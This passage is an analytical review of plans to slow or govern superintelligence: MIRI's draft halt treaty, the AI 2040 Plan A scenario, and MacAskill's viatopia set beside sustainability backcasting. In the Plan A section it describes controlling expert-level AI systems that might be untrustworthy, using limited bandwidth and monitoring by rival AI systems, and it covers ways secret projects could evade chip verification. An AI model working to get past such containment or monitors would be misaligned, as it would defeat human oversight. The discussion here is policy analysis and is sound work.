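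This does work backward from the goal, deriving each rule from the one before by a calculation that others can check. But some links are weaker than others. Tracking new chips looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Finding existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find, yet the draft requires countries to find clusters of 17. Countries would use sales records, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, including asylum.

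Challenge inspections have a more basic weakness, which is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus, and these two countries are the council's first members. To compensate, the draft encourages both to rely on their own intelligence services. As a last resort, it also allows "Protective Actions" against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence, including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, countries must first try other measures, such as sanctions.

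Few of the energy backcasts were so explicit about what happens when someone misses a step. The threat may not be credible against a nuclear power, though. The draft asks countries not to retaliate against measured strikes, but a government that has broken the treaty to build superintelligence seems unlikely to honour that clause.

The draft's dates begin only once the treaty is in force. For the period before that, Scher and colleagues describe stages of growing trust between the United States and China, starting with a joint declaration, followed by information sharing and then negotiations. They do not date these stages, and they present the sequence as one hypothetical route. They also accept that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist.

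### Whether the compute limit tracks capability

A limit on compute works only if a given amount of compute keeps producing roughly the same capability. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

| Years after the treaty starts | Compute needed to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model from year 0 |
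|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 4.2 | 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

If this trend continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would need 10²² after a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval in about a week, using 16 chips that inspectors would not have to know about. A model trained at the legal limit in year five would be as capable as one trained with 243 times that much compute in year zero. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

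The draft treaty would ban the research that causes the trend, including work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list, and inspectors would test the resulting models to see whether progress was continuing anyway. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty. It would also let either the United States or China block a stricter limit when algorithms improved.

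The research ban is therefore as important as the compute limit, and it is much harder to verify. Scher and colleagues hope to verify it by monitoring researchers, since they estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000, of whom a few hundred are critical. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might make progress undetected. AI systems could also do the research. In August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem capable enough for this to matter, so the draft focuses on training. That assumption now looks out of date, because AI does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. By the draft's reasoning, a treaty signed today would probably also have to control how people use existing models.

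Growth in computing power also makes a pause harder to maintain, even if no algorithm improves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. In its example, compute doubles every six months while both countries keep their promise not to train stronger models. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have far more chips. The leading country would have less and less time to respond, so it would need closer and more expensive monitoring. The pause is worthwhile for both sides for almost 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would be worthwhile for nearly 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to begin.

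The exact months mean little because Gan chose the inputs for illustration, taking some from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own plan for a slowdown. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the draft partly addresses it by letting the Executive Council cap the number of new AI chips made each year, which would slow the process Gan describes. The draft makes this cap optional, but if Gan is right, it should probably be compulsory.

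### Who may end the halt

The treaty would have no expiry date. The Executive Council could amend it by consensus, so the United States and China would decide between them when development could resume, unless they had admitted other members. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations, which the council would not have to adopt.

The treaty's article on duration does not set a test for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions but leave the details open. Alignment researchers would need to have spent several years successfully solving the problems they set out to solve. Experts would have to agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about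 unemployment or the concentration of power.

These are sensible goals, but they are much vaguer than the rules for starting the halt. Whether a cluster exceeds 16 H100s is a clear yes-or-no question, but two rival governments could argue for years about whether experts agree, and the one that expected to gain from resuming would have a motive to see agreement early.

Some researchers think the halt could be short because AI itself could do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might be dangerous before anyone has solved it. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could later shorten.

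The suggested evidence would also be difficult to collect during a halt. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers could spend decades building an excellent record on weaker models without showing that their methods would work on stronger ones. The draft allows exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, which researchers could use to test their methods on somewhat more capable systems. But each exception would add some of the risk the halt is meant to prevent, and either the United States or China could veto it.

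## AI 2040: Plan A, a dated plan for delaying superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for slowing AI down that has both a start date and an end date. Its predecessor, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), predicted a race to superintelligence that would end in human extinction or in permanent power for a few people. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and five co-authors propose that governments instead delay superintelligence by about ten years and use the time to make it safe.

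*Plan A* recommends a set of policies that its authors do not expect governments to adopt. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, but it also predicts the effects of those policies. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, which includes trying to thwart the United States.

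### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

The plan ends with superintelligence that people have good reason to trust. Many companies in several countries would have reached the frontier of AI together, so no single company or government would control it. According to the project's announcement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no deal.

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
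|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| January 2030 | After a temporary halt, companies resume training more capable models under joint rules |
| Early 2030s | Both governments raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, at the same rate and at the same time |
| Mid-2030s | Companies pause at about the level of top human experts |
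| About 2040 | Aligned AI systems take over some powers of government, and superintelligence follows |

During the pause, companies would run millions or even billions of expert-level systems, many of them on alignment research. Nobody would know at first whether these systems were trustworthy, so the plan relies on what researchers call control, which means containing an AI so well that it could do no serious harm even if it tried. The data centres would have so little outgoing bandwidth that stealing a model over the network would take decades. AI systems from rival companies and countries would watch everything the models did and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. The authors do not think these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one.

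Around 2040, once people were very sure the AI systems were aligned, they would hand those systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The American president and the Chinese leader would still make policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards in the story, but Alexander says this is only for narrative flow, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems advise it. The 2040 in the title is therefore a much firmer date for the handover than for superintelligence.

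Plan A is slower than the race its authors expect without it, but it still assumes very fast economic growth. Expert-level AI soon takes over most office work, and the US government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, finds this growth implausible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers his objection that the plan moves far too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal and part of working organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the plan is too optimistic about growth, but in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a sympathetic survey of the debate, he argues that it would still work if growth were slower. That seems right for inspections and data centres, but it is less clear for the politics, because the dividend gives voters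 who have lost their jobs a reason to keep supporting the deal.

### Finding the chips

Plan A, like the draft treaty of 2025, depends on knowing where the world's AI chips are. New chips are again easier to track, because the few companies that design and make them are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The US and Chinese governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check compliance.

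Most existing chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the others through sales records. The authors estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Owners would then move the chips to declared sites, where inspectors from the other country could install monitoring equipment. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

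The plan assumes that each country hides as much as it can, so its safety depends on how long a secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent would take to build superintelligence. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open research questions by a co-author of the plan, gives a rule for estimating this. With a tenth of the computing power, the final burst of progress to superintelligence would take about six times as long (80 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 8 times).

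A project with 1.5 per cent of the chips has about one 67th of the total. If the same rule holds for larger reductions, progress slows by a factor of 6 for every factor of 10 in computing power:

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ 67) = 6^1.82 ≈ 26

The secret project would therefore need about 26 years to do work that would take a year with all the chips, or between 10 and 44 years across Larsen's range. This agrees with the authors' conclusion, as Alexander reports it, that it would need more than a decade.

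The calculation leaves out some things that would help the secret project, including any algorithms it could copy from legal companies. Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The plan could probably tolerate an error of a few years, but not an error of ten years.

### Open research and vulnerable data centres

"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes total research transparency, which would require AI companies to publish their algorithms and training code. Outside researchers could then check how companies train their models, and regulators in each country could see what the other was allowing. Publication would also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. It would greatly reduce the profit from discovering a better algorithm, which the plan intends because such a discovery can't be undone.

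Companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models secret. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can easily remove its safeguards. Most of the training data would also stay in a closed database that only AI systems could audit in full, so "total transparency" is something of an exaggeration. In a discussion below the reply to Krier, Larsen says that total transparency is not essential to Plan A and that a looser version would also work.

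The most unusual part of the plan is "mutually assured compute destruction", an idea adapted from nuclear deterrence. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. A country that broke the deal to race would therefore lose most of the chips it needed.

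Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that placing data centres next door to rivals could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has weapons that would survive a surprise attack. These data centres would not, so during a false alarm each government would be tempted to strike or seize first. He also points out that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests.

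The destruction might also be unequal. The blogger 1a3orn notes that China might come out ahead if its economy depended less on AI chips, and could then have a reason to trigger the collapse. Hidden chips add to this problem because they are a tiny share of the total while the deal lasts, but could be much of what remained after both sides had destroyed their declared sites.

### The alternative of a full shutdown

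"AI 2040: Plan A" compares its plan with four other courses the United States could take. In Plan B, the United States sabotages its rivals to gain time. In Plan C, the leading American developers use up whatever lead they have doing safety work. Plan D is the present race. Plan S is a complete shutdown of frontier AI development, and the authors treat only this one as a serious competitor to Plan A.

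The 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one version of Plan S. Larsen describes others that differ in what would allow development to resume, such as progress in alignment, a reliable lie detector for AI, or ways to make humans more intelligent.

Alexander gives four reasons for not waiting that long:

- Treaties break down. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.
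- A secret project gets closer to superintelligence every year.
- Better chips and algorithms would eventually defeat the inspectors, as they would under the draft treaty.
- Other dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, continue in the meantime.

The first three apply to any slowdown, including Plan A. They are reasons to finish the work quickly, but whether they favour Plan A over Plan S depends on how much can be learned only by building more capable AI. "AI 2040: Plan A" likewise says a shutdown would be preferable if the deal were stable and if scaling up early in the deal did little for safety.

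Some readers suggested dismantling the supply chain for advanced chips, including the factories and the machines that equip them, because governments would find a new factory much more easily than a new algorithm. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a large advantage in a world without data centres, though little in a world full of them.

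Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, doubts Plan A for a different reason. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Yet he calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and he thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

### Which steps come from the end state

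Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* forward, one period after another, without aiming at a particular ending. *AI 2040* has a goal, and it cites the IEA's net zero roadmap as a precedent for this kind of planning. Its authors also partly followed Robinson's advice to backcasters. They say they often wrote up an idea that seemed good, found that it contradicted another part of the vision, and had to choose between them.

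Only some of the steps follow from the goal, however.

| Part of the plan | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Accounting for nearly all chips | Worked backward: nobody can limit computers they cannot find |
| Pause at expert level | Worked backward: the authors think people could still contain AI at this level, but not far above it |
| Finishing within a decade or two | Worked backward: after that, the deal may fail or a secret project may succeed |
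| Deal in 2029 | Told forward: a forecast of public alarm and the 2028 election |
| Rapid growth and the citizens' dividend | Told forward: predicted effects of expert-level AI |
| Alignment solved by about 2040 | Told forward: a hope about what the AI researchers will achieve |

The last row is the plan's weakest point as a backcast. The IEA could calculate when sales of petrol cars had to end because it knew how long cars last. Nobody knows how much research alignment requires, so AI 2040 bases the length of the pause on how much time the deal could probably provide, and its story has the researchers finish within that time. Alexander expects the AI systems to contribute tens of billions of researcher-years, but there is no figure for how many are needed.

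The dates are also less firm than they look. Larsen says the restart in January 2030 could slip if governments were not yet confident in their security. Their eventual agreement on whether anyone could steal the models matters more than the restart date. According to Mowshowitz, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised drafts of the plan, recommended removing the dates. Mowshowitz disagrees, and expects critics would have dismissed an undated plan as useless. On balance the dates are worth having, since a reader in 2029 will be able to see whether the plan is late. But a planner needs to know which dates can move, and the main story does not make that easy to tell.

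Ngo's main complaint was "selective optimism", meaning that readers cannot easily tell which good outcomes the authors recommend working towards, which they predict, and which they included to make the story end well. The authors partly concede the point. In their reply to Krier, they say they wish they had separated description from recommendation better, and they published a supplement listing their assumptions. They still think scenarios are better than ordinary policy papers, which in their view mostly avoid making real claims about the future.

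### The odds

Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, likewise wrote when the plan came out that it was unlikely to happen but that pushing for something like it seemed worthwhile. The authors' analysis also gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

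If "happening" means that governments adopt the plan, multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 1.6 per cent (0.03 × 0.52) to 7.8 per cent (0.15 × 0.52) that they adopt it and it then lasts ten years in good condition.

The second figure also shows why the authors want to move quickly. A 48 per cent chance of failure over ten years equals about 6.3 per cent a year if the risk is constant.

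| Years after the deal begins | Chance that it is still in good condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72 per cent |
| 11 (2029 to 2040) | 49 per cent |
| 20 | 27 per cent |
| 30 | 14 per cent |

On these numbers the deal has about an even chance of lasting until the handover, and a shutdown that needed 30 years would probably fail. But a shutdown's risk of failure could be quite different, because governments might resent it more if it brings them no new wealth, or find it easier to keep if there is less to fight over.

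Kokotajlo told the news site Axios that it is good to recommend what would actually help, even to an audience that probably will not listen. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo also wants the plan to give people a minimum standard. Anyone who hears a politician propose an AI policy can ask where it leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. A plan with a 3 per cent chance of adoption can serve as that standard, but this is different from telling a government what to do next year.

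### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A assumes the political change on which the rest of the plan depends. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI, but they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees whose research and who inspects sites with military links. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms most likely to attract Beijing and most likely to be unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

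Friedman also doubts that either government could do what the story requires. An American president would need legislation and money from Congress and the Senate's consent to a formal treaty, and would face lawsuits from data centre owners. China is good at directing industry but has little experience of independent audits or of disclosing military work truthfully. He thinks the story in effect gives each country the strengths of both.

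Timing is also a problem. The story goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, but he says that the project's own assessment of verification technology lists many essential systems that do not yet exist, and important work that is behind schedule or that nobody has started.

The authors answered similar doubts about China when Krier raised them. They argue that the present course is terrible for China because it is losing the race, and that its leaders will realise this as American AI pulls ahead. Friedman thinks the authors mistake disagreement for ignorance, since Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. 1a3orn adds that China may not fall behind. He puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots.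 Kokotajlo accepts that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but says that the United States would then have more.

Events since July give some support to both sides. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments about slowing down, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Concern about catastrophic risks had also put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). By November, however, Washington wanted a two-year lead before it would talk to Beijing, according to Mahmood's *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026), which argues that past arms control worked only between equals. Such a lead would, by Kokotajlo's reasoning, make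 a deal more attractive to China, but it would also give the United States much less reason to offer one.

Mowshowitz answers such doubts with the example of the pandemic. In January 2020 hardly anyone expected governments to close most of the economy and hand out trillions of dollars, but within months they did. He also notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them. These examples show that political will can appear suddenly. But the pandemic measures were temporary and each country could adopt them alone, whereas Plan A needs two rivals to cooperate for more than ten years.

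Like Lovins, the authors can say that their plan has not failed, since nobody has tried it. Friedman's suggestions would make their plan easier to test. He would begin with crisis hotlines, advance notice of large projects, limited inspections of civilian sites and concessions that either side could withdraw. Governments could take any of these steps well before 2029 and use the results to judge whether trust was growing. Plan A could then be a possible endpoint in the distant future.

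Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure whether superintelligence is coming soon, suggests another way to create the will for a slowdown. People who disagree about AI would agree in advance on events that would prove one side right, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them happened within a set time, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes this in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already ignored many warning signs that once seemed obvious.

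### Settling disputes under the deal

1a3orn's main objection is that the plan contains only half of a deal. "AI 2040: Plan A" explains in detail how each country would see the other's computing power and could destroy it, but explains very little about how the two governments would decide what to allow. When a worrying training method appears in the story, countries ban it if a majority, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe.

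International agreements usually exist to replace that kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling complaints, so a dispute does not have to be decided by which member is stronger. Under Plan A, a government that objected to something could argue, threaten or destroy a large part of both economies. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

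The problem is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons because the warning signs are less clear. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it. Only experts might be able to tell that an AI project was becoming dangerous, and they often disagree. A government therefore could not be sure that its rival would destroy data centres only for the agreed reason.

Kokotajlo replies that the authors discussed how much structure to include, decided to leave it open, and would gladly adopt a better proposal. He adds that even a loose arrangement with shared research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present. That may be true once a deal is in place, but it does not answer 1a3orn's point that governments would hesitate to sign one. The authors probably also left the structure open because it is hard to design. A voting rule that lets other countries break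 a tie would worry both powers, and one that gives each a veto could leave them deadlocked while a danger grew.

### How much the plan fixes in advance

Krier objects to drawing up any large plan beforehand. He says governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, whereas Plan A is a step-by-step guide for the entire economy that "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. He would rather societies muddle through, as they usually have, with precautions for a few specific dangers such as engineered diseases. He also thinks people learn about a technology by building it, and that a pause at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have left the world knowing far less about AI safety.

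"AI 2040: Plan A" replies that its plan allows much more trial and error than a race does. The plan gives companies and governments about ten more years to experiment, whereas in a race developers would have a few months at most before they had to trust their AI systems. Several companies would try different approaches to alignment, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous methods. The paper agrees that pausing at GPT-2 would have been a mistake, and gives this as its reason for scaling up to the highest level that people can control before pausing.

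Both sides have a point, because the plan is flexible about some things and rigid about others. Dates can move, the ceiling on capabilities can rise faster or slower, and no one has to choose an alignment method beforehand. But a government that regretted publishing its companies' algorithms could not make them secret again. One reader of the authors' reply argued that compulsory transparency is a very large change to make at the outset, so someone could fairly think the plan fixes too much without misrepresenting it. Larsen says total transparency is not essential, so it would be safer to start with the looser version and extend it if it works.

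Krier's other main worry is abuse of power by the state. The plan requires equipment that taps the data passing through data centres, and he thinks AI 2040 considers how governments might cheat on each other far more carefully than how they might spy on their citizens. The authors reply that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that under Plan A the public would see it too. However, the plan's promises of private AI use have no enforcement mechanism comparable to the one protecting the deal between the two countries. Kokotajlo has said that the plan would still work fairly well with much more private use, which suggests that its privacy rules could be much stronger.

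### Holding AI at expert level

Under the pause, companies would stop just short of superintelligence for about five years. In the authors' default forecast, AI goes from matching top experts in every field to superintelligence in about two months, so the pause would have to lengthen that interval roughly thirtyfold.

Under Larsen's rule, a tenth of the computing power makes progress six times slower, so making it 30 times slower would require cutting the computing power for capabilities research by a factor of about 80. The ends of his range give factors of about 40 and 500. Even if the total stock of chips did not grow, almost 99 per cent of that computing power would have to stay out of such research. In the story the stock grows enormously, so the permitted share is much smaller.

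Researcher Tom Davidson is concerned about the extra chips that would exist under Plan A, which he calls "dry tinder". Companies would build huge numbers of data centres and use them for medicine, industry and alignment. If the rules broke down, the owners could quickly switch them to making AI more capable, and progress might be faster than if there had been no deal. This is a serious drawback, because the deal has roughly even odds of failing or weakening within ten years. The plan's main safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, which would remove the chips as soon as the deal failed. It works only if both governments carry out the threat quickly.

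Other critics think a better algorithm would end the pause even if no chips changed hands. Researchers have often published important advances freely, and a sufficiently efficient method might produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One commenter on the plan answers that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale or computing power. Plan A argues that publication would remove much of the commercial motive for finding new methods. That may be true on average, but the plan would have billions of expert-level AI systems doing research, and they could make a dangerous discovery while working on something else.

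Larsen responds to Davidson's criticism by suggesting a version of the plan in which governments hold AI back mainly by limiting the number of chips. He says this would be easier to enforce and would leave less computing power to fuel rapid AI progress if the deal collapsed. It would also mean fewer AI researchers working on alignment and much less of the wealth that helps make the deal attractive.

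## Viatopia, a waystation in place of a final goal

*AI 2040* describes one future and the route to it almost year by year. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, doubts that anyone knows enough to choose a final goal. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a stage from which society would probably reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that is.

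The idea grew out of MacAskill's earlier essay series, *Better Futures* (2025). According to Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), the series argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter about as much as survival, and that the best future is probably a very narrow target. If so, existential security is not enough, because a society could be safe forever and still miss most of what it could have achieved.

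### Why MacAskill rejects both blueprints and piecemeal reform

MacAskill objects to utopias because writers since Plato have designed ideal societies that later readers found appalling, and he expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. The usual alternative is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill thinks this is inadequate for superintelligence, because many huge problems will arrive at once and progress on some will hinder progress on others. For example, faster AI development might cure diseases sooner but leave less time to make the technology safe.

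MacAskill's alternative is to aim for a waystation, which he calls viatopia, much as travellers lost in the wilderness who don't know where to go can climb to higher ground and look around. He and Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what a good future would be. This is one possible viatopia, though MacAskill no longer assumes it must be long, since superintelligence might do centuries of thinking in a short time.

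He lists some conditions provisionally, starting from an idea of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for the equivalent for a whole society and suggests five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
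- the ability to gain from trade
- very low catastrophic risk

He adds five conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, help people achieve what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

### An exact definition that is hard to use

A footnote to the essay defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

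To see what this allows, score the best feasible outcome at 100 and extinction at 0.

| Society's prospects | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to have a future worth 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Even chance of 100 or extinction | 50 | Yes |
| 60 per cent chance of 100, otherwise a dystopia worth −100 | 20 | No |

The first society qualifies although it has no chance of a near-best future. (MacAskill later described a near-best future, in an interview, as at least 90 per cent as good as the best.) The second qualifies despite a 50 per cent risk of extinction, which is too high to count as very low. The exact definition is therefore looser than the informal one and conflicts with the list of conditions.

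It is also impossible to observe, because no ideal observer is available and people disagree about how to score a future. The list of conditions is a better place to start planning.

### Popper, Sen and Gaus on the use of ideals

The case for piecemeal reform comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argued that rebuilding a whole society to a blueprint requires a few people to hold great power for a long time. Any large change hurts somebody, so the planners learn to ignore complaints, including those that would show them their mistakes. They also change so many things at once that they cannot tell which change caused which result. By the time they finish, the next generation may want something else, and the earlier sacrifices would then have been for nothing.

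Popper preferred to reform one institution at a time, such as health insurance. If a reform fails, the damage is limited and people can try again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects this with his wider hope that citizens would examine their institutions as critically as scientists examine theories.

MacAskill's complaint that protopianism cannot set priorities is not quite fair to Popper, who wanted reformers to fight the "greatest and most urgent evils" and did not forbid them to have an ideal. The more serious problem is that Popper's method assumes people can correct their mistakes, which they could not do if a misaligned superintelligence took control, so preserving options is partly a way to keep his method usable.

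The economist Amartya Sen doubted that ideals help much, even when they are harmless. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that people can compare two policies without knowing what perfect justice would be. A review in La Vie des idées cites his example that knowing Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help someone compare the heights of two others. Valentini, a political theorist who is critical of Sen, summarises him as claiming that an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for such comparisons.

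Sen argues that knowing the best option is not sufficient for ranking the others, because an option that more closely resembles the best can still be worse. A person who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. The same problem applies to milestones. A society that meets eight of MacAskill's ten conditions could be worse off than one that meets six, for example if it has great technological capability but lacks the ability to avoid war.

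Sen's method works less well when an immediate improvement leads away from a much larger one. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a reply to Sen published by Crooked Timber, gives the example of a more just society that people could reach only by sacrificing one generation for later ones, and argues that theories about such choices need an account of perfect justice.

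Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, examined this problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictured possible societies as points on a landscape, with similar societies close together and height showing how just each one is. On a smooth landscape with one peak, people can reach the top by climbing step by step, without knowing where it is. On a completely jagged landscape, knowing where the ideal is doesn't help, because societies close to it may be very unjust. Knowing the ideal is therefore useful only on landscapes between these extremes.

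Suppose six societies lie in a row, and people can move only to the next one:

| Society | A (today) | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 55 | 50 | 35 | 60 | 90 |

Reformers who accept only improvements will stop at B, because they have to pass through C and D, which are worse than B, to reach F. Suppose an attempt either reaches F or gets stuck at D. Its expected score is higher than that of staying at B if its chance of success, p, is above 36 per cent (90p + 35(1 − p) > 55). This calculation leaves out the losses of people who live through the bad years.

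Gaus thought people know a fair amount about societies like their own and very little about distant ones. They can be confident about B, but F's score and the chance of reaching F are mostly guesses. Someone devoted to the ideal will therefore keep asking people to give up fairly certain gains for very uncertain ones, which is what Gaus means by "tyranny" in his title.

MacAskill's footnotes use the same comparison with hill-climbing. Viatopia is supposed to avoid the problem because a waystation is nearer than the final goal, but reaching it may also require a descent. In an interview published in April 2026, MacAskill accepted that aiming for viatopia could delay some of AI's benefits. A society with superintelligence is also very far from our own on Gaus's landscape. David Mathers similarly asks, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better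 at describing viatopia. MacAskill's best answer is probably that some of his conditions, such as avoiding war, are already familiar.

### Backcasting from principles

Energy and environmental planners had the same idea long before MacAskill. Holmberg and Robèrt (2000), in *Backcasting from non-overlapping sustainability principles*, set out a method that plans from conditions every sustainable society must meet, without describing any particular one. They developed it with The Natural Step, the Swedish organisation whose work with businesses Quist describes. In a sustainable society:

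- substances from the Earth's crust, such as metals and fossil carbon, do not systematically build up in nature
- substances that society produces do not systematically build up in nature
- people do not systematically degrade nature by physical means, such as overharvesting
- people everywhere can meet their needs

The Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development (FSSD)* explains that researchers arrived at these by listing the basic ways a society can destroy the natural and social systems it depends on, then putting a "not" into each. The Natural Step compares the result to checkmate, since a chess player knows the rule for winning without knowing where the pieces will end up. It also warns that a very specific scenario can discourage invention.

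These principles are more exact than Quist's shorthand of "diminishing emissions", because they require concentrations to stop rising. But carbon dioxide could stop rising at 450 or 550 parts per million and satisfy the principle either way, so planners still have to choose a level, as the Royal Commission did for Britain.

Holmberg and Robèrt choose steps by looking for investments that leave room for later changes and pay for themselves fairly soon. Lovins's neighbourhood hot-water tank, which could run on coal at first and solar heat later, would have met the first criterion.

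One well-known user is the American carpet company Interface, which Brian Nattrass and Mary Altomare describe in *The Natural Step for Business* (1999). Its founder, Ray Anderson, wanted to eliminate the company's environmental damage, and the company later set a deadline of 2020. In 2019, Interface reported that it had cut greenhouse gas emissions from its carpet factories by 96 per cent since 1996, and the carbon footprint of its carpet tiles by 69 per cent.

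Interface clearly changed, but it is much less clear that the principles caused the change. Anderson traced his change of mind to a book by the environmentalist Paul Hawken, which he read in 1994. The principles may have affected which changes Interface made, but there is no similar company without them for comparison. Holmberg's 1998 paper on the method also relies on examples from companies that chose to use it. Research at Chalmers University, including Holmén's thesis *Navigating Sustainability Transformations*, has evaluated newer forms of backcasting, but much of it concerns what participants learned. There is good evidence that organisations can plan from principles, but only weak evidence that doing so changes what they decide.

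OERu's *Coloring Fun*, from an online course on the method, lists five tests for a set of principles, which should be necessary, sufficient, general, concrete and distinct. MacAskill's list does badly on most of them:

- Material abundance may not be necessary, since a fairly poor but wise society could be on a good path.
- The list may not be sufficient either. Mathers points out that it does not mention concentrated power or wealth.
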